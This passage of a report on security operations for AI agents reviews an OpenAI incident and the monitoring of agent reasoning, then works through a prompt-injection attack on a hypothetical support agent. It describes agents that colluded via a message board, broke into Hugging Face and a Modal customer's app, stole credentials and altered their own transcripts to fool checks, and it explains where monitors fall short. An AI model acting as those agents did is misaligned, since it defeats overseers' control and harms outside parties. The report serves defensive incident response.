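| 5 July, administrator control | A named person would have to approve the restart | Would that person know about the message board? |
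| 19 July, identity alert | A pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets | Does the deadline cover security alerts as well as the reasoning monitor's? |

The doubt about 27 June is the most serious because the responders were right about the cause. OpenAI could remove that doubt by defining a false alarm as an alert about activity that the task permits. An alert about the agents' port sweep would then not count as a false alarm, regardless of who or what caused the sweep.

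All three alerts that OpenAI describes, including the one on 5 July, came at a weekend. Three alerts are too few to show that weekend staffing affected the decisions, but AI agents also run at weekends, so paging staff at any hour is a sensible change.

### Would the monitor have paged someone a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues didn't test this, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were outside their assignment. But the transcripts they describe make the claim plausible.

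The agents were often frank in their reasoning and showed little interest in disguising it, though many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. On 8 July, more than two days before the break-in, the agent that started the main message board wrote, "Could communicate via cache names!" Later, another wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, so even the reasoning of an agent that behaved well could have alerted a monitor.

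The monitor also had many chances to catch them. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Even if the monitor had only a 10 per cent chance of flagging each agent, the chance of missing all 53 would be 0.9^53, or about 0.4 per cent, assuming independence. That assumption is doubtful, because the agents ran on closely related models and wrote about the same discovery in similar terms. If the monitor didn't classify messages between agents as serious, it might have missed all of them. OpenAI's responders knew about a message board on 27 June and didn't consider it a reason to stop.

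The claim is also weaker because OpenAI's monitoring might have protected Hugging Face but still been too late for someone else. A page just over a day before the break-in would have come early on 10 July. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for two days, and on the morning of 9 July they had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider.

OpenAI doesn't say how it tested its claim about the reasoning monitor that is supposed to page its staff. It does describe preliminary experiments on a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. On some of the transcripts, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it improve its searches of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from the same improvements, success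 on this incident would be weak evidence that it could catch a new one. The Medicare intrusion doesn't provide that evidence either, because it was found in a review of past activity.

A fairer test would use transcripts from incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't seen, and would report false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 agents in a week and 1,200 of them join a message board. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others raises 1,080 real alerts and 288 false ones, so about four in five are real. In a week with the same number of agents but no message board, it raises 300 alerts, all false. Dismissing them would take 150 hours at half an hour each. Only the most severe alerts page anyone, which reduces the load, but after enough quiet weeks responders may start to dismiss alerts too easily. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's false-positive rate.

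Responders might also struggle to understand the alert. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages and reasoning hard to follow without a lot of context, even with six days at OpenAI and about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing for their analysis, while a responder has half an hour. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* worries that one employee may have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, using summaries written by other models. Those models might describe the agents' behaviour too kindly. Wijk and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. These difficulties are a good reason to pause when in doubt, so that a responder who can't make sense of the alert in 30 minutes can stop the run without having to prove anything.

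### When agents tamper with the record

A monitor that reads tool calls also depends on an accurate record of those calls. The agents wrongly believed that a model would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to change them and eventually made the transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

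All the cases they found were small experiments, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. They couldn't rule out having missed a better-disguised case. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors read a different record.

A company can protect itself by comparing the agent's transcript with a log that the agent can't change, as in the earlier comparison of the support agent's trace with the database log. If the agent can run commands, the second log has to come from outside the agent's environment. OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines, which could provide such a log. But the agents stole sensor credentials on 19 July, which shows that the sensors need protection too.

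Reasoning monitors may be less useful against the planted email than they would have been in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents at OpenAI often wrote that they were exceeding their task. A support agent that treats an attacker's text as a genuine instruction may write only that it needs to look up forty customers and send the results to the address given. A monitor would have to compare that plan with the agent's actual job, and would need the planted email to trace the plan to its source. The company may also not have the reasoning at all, since some providers, including OpenAI, don't show it to customers in full. The company could measure how much the reasoning helps by running a monitor on the traces of its 50 test attacks, once with whatever reasoning the provider supplies and once with only the tool calls.

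## Who acts on a signal, and how fast

An accurate alert is useful only if the person who receives it knows what to do next and has permission to do it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to the right test run but saw no reason to stop it. A year earlier, people who monitor AI systems for a living had told NIST about this kind of uncertainty.

### What practitioners told NIST

For their report on monitoring AI systems after release, Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. They invited 33 experts from US federal agencies to one and 26 outside experts to another, and 157 people attended the third, which was for NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks into themes.

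One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another comment was "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These are individual comments from the hosts' notes, and they don't show how many organisations lack a plan. Complaints were to be expected because the hosts had asked attendees to name gaps and barriers.

The report covers attacks less than its title might suggest. It defines security monitoring as measuring where a system is vulnerable to attack and misuse, which is closer to producing a posture finding than to catching an attacker. The only barrier it lists under security alone is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, such as a model acting differently when someone is watching. The planted email attack can work without a deceptive model. The report's review of papers stopped in June 2025, before the Drift thefts and the intrusions of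 2026.

### What the published frameworks leave open

A company looking for a plan could start with NIST's general advice on incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues). NIST (2025) finalised this version in April 2025. It spreads incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For the support agent, preparing for an incident therefore includes the inventory and the database permissions as well as the SOC's procedures. But NIST wrote the advice for every organisation's response team, so it doesn't specify who at this company may switch off the agent, or within how many minutes.

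NIST plans to adapt it for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. The planted email would belong in Part A, and an agent that confuses two customers with the same name would belong in Part B. The two kinds of incident can look alike at first, so the company should use the same procedure for both until someone has read the email the agent was handling.

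A second NIST document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies the same framework to three areas, which NIST calls Secure, Defend and Thwart. Protecting the support agent comes under Secure, using a model to triage alerts comes under Defend, and stopping a fraudster's AI-written invoices comes under Thwart. The division is useful to a company whose managers use "AI attack" for all three.

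The profile is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gave its status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. The profile's new name follows an executive order that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft's outcomes are flexible enough for many kinds of organisation. The drawbacks of that flexibility came up at a workshop in January, where the discussion included consistent terms, specific, risk-based guidance, and worked use cases, NIST reports.

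*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the most concrete of the recent documents. Its ten voluntary practices include securing the monitors, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

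Its central term, the "control incident", covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. This would include the actions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face but not the planted email, because, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection. A company that copied the definition into its own rules could have no procedure for the attack it is most likely to face. It can still use the idea of a "near-miss", an event that could easily have become an incident, for injections that the agent follows until a control stops the email.

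All this guidance is based mostly on expert opinion, earlier standards and, for the ten practices, NIST's experience of testing advanced models. That is a reasonable basis for a checklist, but it gives little help in choosing between a 15-minute and a one-hour deadline. A company has to work that out from its own figures.

### An operating model for the support agent

A security operating model is the agreed arrangement of signals, owners, deadlines and powers by which an organisation detects attacks and responds to them. The company's could look like this:

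| Signal | Where to find it | Owner | Deadline | Power to stop the agent | Condition for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alert: the agent opens someone else's record, then emails an outside address | SIEM, with a link to the trace | Analyst on duty | Decide within 15 minutes | The analyst, without asking anyone. A program pauses the agent if nobody decides in time | The analyst has identified the cause and listed any customers affected |
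| Low-severity alert: many lookups, a refused lookup or a blocked injection | SIEM | Analyst on duty | Same day | The analyst, if an attack succeeded | The analyst has written down the reason and checked for other attempts by the same sender |
| Telemetry gap: fields are missing, or the database log has lookups that no trace contains | SIEM | Agent's developer | Explain within 1 hour, repair within 1 day | SOC lead, if there is no explanation after 1 hour | A test email produces every field, and the logs agree |
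| Posture finding: the agent's account can open every record | Inventory | Manager of customer support | Temporary rule within 2 days, repair within 6 weeks | Head of security, if the repair is late | A test lookup of someone else's record fails |
| Red-team finding: a test email worked | Register of findings, with trace identifiers | Author of the detection rule | Tested alert within 5 working days | Head of security, if the attack works and raises no alert | The rule catches new variants, and the developers have repaired the weakness or a named manager has accepted it |
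| Outside report: a customer, supplier or stranger describes a problem | SOC ticket | Analyst on duty | Read within 30 minutes | The analyst | The search of the records is complete, and the sender has an answer |

The last row needs an address that somebody watches at all hours. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

The 15-minute deadline is based on how fast the agent can lose data. Suppose an attacker sends one planted email a minute and each yields forty records. If the alert takes 2 minutes to arrive and the analyst uses her full 15, the attacker gets about 680 records. If the alert sits unread for nine hours until the morning shift, he gets about 21,600. Halving the analyst's time in the first case would protect about 300 records. Limiting the agent to five lookups per task would protect almost 600 and would work even when no one is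 awake, so the company should set that limit before it tries to shorten the response time.

How much a pause delays the agent's work matters too. The agent handles 5,000 emails a day, and its rule raises about four false alarms a week. Pausing for 15 minutes each time would delay about 210 of the week's 35,000 emails, none by more than 15 minutes. That delay seems acceptable for stopping an attack early, which is why the analyst in the table doesn't need a manager's approval. The rule with a 2 per cent false-positive rate would raise 100 false alarms a day, and pausing for each would take 25 hours a day. A company can let a program stop its agent only if the rule that triggers the stop is precise enough.

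Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. It could require both the SOC lead and the agent's developer to agree, after checking that the same email no longer works. The customer support manager shouldn't decide alone, because she will have a growing queue of unanswered customers.

"Stop" can also mean several things. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop in May 2026 that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. Participants wanted more attention to containment based on what an agent has permission to do. The company could give its analyst three controls:

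- Holding outgoing email keeps data in, while the agent goes on reading and drafting.
- Pausing the agent leaves new email in the mailbox, but `svc_crm_02` still works for anyone who has stolen its password.
- Disabling `svc_crm_02` cuts off the agent and the thief, along with any other program that uses the account.

The analyst needs to know about those other programs beforehand. If the company's billing system also logs in as `svc_crm_02`, she will rightly hesitate to disable the account. Giving the agent its own account removes the problem.

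### One attack by the clock

Suppose the planted email arrives before the database team finishes its repair and before the lookup limit is in place.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:42 | The agent reads the email, opens forty records and sends them to the attacker |
| 10:44 | The rule raises a high-severity alert and pages the analyst |
| 10:49 | She opens the trace, sees that none of the forty customer numbers is the sender's, and reads the planted text |
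| 10:52 | She pauses the agent and holds its outgoing email |
| 10:53 | A program copies the evidence to locked storage and suspends the deletion of old records |
| 10:58 | A second planted email arrives and stays unread in the mailbox |
| 11:05 | She disables `svc_crm_02` |
| 11:20 | A search for the same wording finds an email that had worked at 16:10 on Monday |
| 11:45 | The company's privacy officer receives a list of 41 customers |
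| 12:30 | Support staff start answering urgent emails by hand |
| 16:00 | The SOC lead and the developer restart the agent without its lookup tool |

The analyst cannot recover the forty records, because they had been sent before the alert appeared. Her pause prevents the loss of any data in the 10:58 email, but only an automatic hold on the outgoing message could have protected the first forty records.

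Monday's email raised no alert because it appeared to come from the victim's own address. The testers had already found that the rule would miss this variant. The attacker took only one record with it. The search found the email because the attacker had reused his wording, which a more careful attacker wouldn't do. The analyst should therefore also search the old traces for other signs, such as the recipient's address.

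The developer pauses the agent before copying any evidence, because the next email could work while she is copying. This is safe only if the pause preserves the evidence. Some hosting platforms replace a stopped program with a fresh copy, which erases temporary files and anything in memory. The pause should therefore block new tasks but leave the program running. She can test this in advance by pausing the agent in the middle of a task and checking what remains.

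The copy made at 10:53 should include:

- the original email with its headers
- the full trace, with the text that went into and came out of the model
- the exact versions of the model, the agent and its standing instructions
- the permissions of `svc_crm_02` at the time
- the database and mail server logs
- the identifiers that the model's provider gave to each request

The versions and permissions are easy to forget because people don't usually think of them as logs. By 16:00 the developer has changed the agent's tools and its account, and without the copy the company could no longer show what the agent had been able to do that morning.

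If most of these records already go to another machine as the agent works, the copying takes seconds. If they exist only on the agent's own machine, the analyst has to choose between keeping evidence and stopping the theft. She should stop the theft, and the company should fix the logging afterwards.

The copy also contains forty people's personal data, so the company should limit access to the people working on the case and set a date for deleting the copy. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants raised the same conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy.

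### What the model's provider can see

The company rents `model-a` from an outside provider, so some of the evidence passes through another organisation's systems.

| Evidence | Provider | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text | Passes through its servers, though it may not keep the text or let staff read it | In the mailbox, and in the trace if content capture is on |
| Whether the sender may see the records | Unknown | In the customer database |
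| The outgoing email | The model's request to send it | Whether it left, and where it went |
| The same attack on other companies | Visible if the provider may compare its customers' traffic | Unknown |
| The model's full reasoning | Available while the model runs | Often only a summary, or nothing |

Neither the provider nor the company has enough information to do the other's job. The provider might recognise the planted text as an injection, but it can't tell whether a request to open customer 2,417's record came from that customer. The company can check the customer number, but doesn't know that the same email went to fifty other businesses last week. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed found legal limits on sharing this information. Activity logs may contain personal data, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their information.

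Anthropic's response to an espionage campaign in 2025 shows how a provider can act on what it sees across accounts. The company noticed suspicious activity in September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected. In November, it reported that a group it named GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and had split the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Each target could have seen only the intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could see the accounts behind all of them.

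The support agent's company can't count on the same help from its AI provider. In the GTG-1002 attack, the attackers used AI through their own accounts, so Anthropic could stop them by closing those accounts. The planted email arrives through the company's account, mixed with thousands of ordinary complaints. If the provider closed that account, it would shut down the company's support desk. It could warn the company instead, but only if it knows whom to call.

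A contract can settle some of this in advance. ExecutiveGov reports that the May workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The support agent's company would want to know how long the provider keeps the text of requests, how to ask it to keep some for longer, how soon it must report an attack it notices, and who answers at night. The company can also send a test question to the provider's emergency contact and time the reply. It shouldn't plan on using the provider's records if a reply takes two days and the records are deleted after one.

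The company should also report the planted text to the provider, which can look for it elsewhere. The report doesn't need to include any of the forty records.

### Telling regulators and customers

Three of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA concern reporting: coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. These practices are voluntary, but the theft of customer records can trigger legal duties, which depend on where the customers live and what the records contain.

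For customers in the European Union, the main reporting deadline comes from privacy law and applies whether or not AI is involved. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, set a limit of 72 hours for notifying a regulator after a company becomes aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours, so the company should check which limit applies. The EU AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but mainly for high-risk systems and the most capable general models. An agent that answers questions about late parcels is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

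It is important to record when somebody first recognised the attack, because the legal time limit runs from that moment. In the example, that is 10:49 on Tuesday, so a 72-hour limit would expire at 10:49 on Friday. The privacy officer receives the list of customers less than an hour into that period. If the analyst had closed the alert as a false alarm and a customer had complained three weeks later, the company would find it much harder to establish when it became aware of the attack, and might have to explain why it hadn't understood its own alert.

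### How to measure the response, and how people cheat

The company could learn most of what it needs to know from three measures. Time to detect runs from the first harmful action until a person recognises the attack. Time to contain runs from then until the attacker can no longer use the agent or its account. The third is the share of red-team findings for which the SOC has a tested alert.

People who run these programmes already worry about such numbers. Attendees at workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to find.

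| Measure | How to improve the number without improving security | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start the clock at the first alert, or leave out attacks found late | Start at the first harmful action, and count missed drills as failures |
| Time to contain | Stop the clock when the agent pauses, though its account still works | Try to use the account |
| Share of red-team findings with a tested alert | Count many easy variants as separate findings | Report each kind of attack separately |

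The detection and containment times for Tuesday's attack depend on where measurement starts and ends. The company took 7 minutes to detect the attack measured from 10:42, but 18 hours and 39 minutes measured from the theft on Monday afternoon. Containment took 3 minutes if the pause counts, or 16 if the account has to be out of use. A manager could truthfully report the shorter time for each.

The average time to detect can also rise when a company gets better at finding attacks. Suppose attackers succeed ten times in a year and the SOC finds five attacks, each after 10 minutes. A new search of old records uncovers three more, each 30 days old. The average rises from 10 minutes to more than 11 days, although the company now knows about eight attacks instead of five. A manager with a target for the average therefore has a reason not to search. The share of unannounced drills that the SOC recognises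 within 15 minutes doesn't have this flaw, because missed drills stay in the denominator.

A company can easily shorten its containment time by pausing the agent at the slightest suspicion, so it should report the hours of lost service alongside that time.

The third measure depends heavily on what counts as a finding. The share is 76 per cent if the register lists the testers' 50 variants of the planted email as 50 findings, but 100 per cent if it lists them as one finding with a tested alert. Easy rewordings would inflate the share, as they would the rule's score. Reporting by kind of attack would show the emails from forged addresses as a gap until somebody closes it. The register should also include the date of each alert's last test.

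### A separate AI security team or the existing SOC

A new AI security team would have some advantages. Its members would know what the agent normally does, could read a trace quickly and would understand why a model might follow a stranger's instructions. Ordinary analysts may lack this knowledge. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that organisations may fail to identify attacks on AI because their security teams don't have the expertise, and workshop attendees described trouble hiring experts and training existing staff.

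Working hours are a serious obstacle to using a separate team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and sickness. The support agent's alerts need only about an hour of work a week. A team that worked office hours would cost less but cover only about 24 per cent of the week. The SOC would have to respond the rest of the time, and it would have less practice because the other team normally handled these alerts.

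With a separate team, information also has to pass from one team to another. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't heard in early July about the agents' messages in May. Separate queues would make it harder to connect the planted email with other attacks by the same person.

For this company, it makes more sense to leave the alerts and the power to pause with the SOC and add one or two specialists to write and test the rules, teach the analysts to read traces, maintain the register of findings and take calls about difficult cases. Since a specialist will be off duty for about three quarters of the week, the instructions attached to each alert have to be good enough for an analyst to act alone. They should say something like "Pause the agent if any customer number differs from the sender's and you can't find an innocent reason" rather than "Consult the AI team".

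A company that trains its own models or runs thousands of agents has enough work for a dedicated team, and its analysts can't learn every agent's normal behaviour. It should still have one queue for urgent alerts and one person in charge of each incident. Published comparisons of the two arrangements are hard to find, but a company can do its own small comparison by running some drills with a specialist on shift and some without. The training has worked if the SOC recognises the attack about as quickly in both. If the SOC recognises it only when the specialist is there, the company is protected only during the specialist's working hours, about 40 a week.
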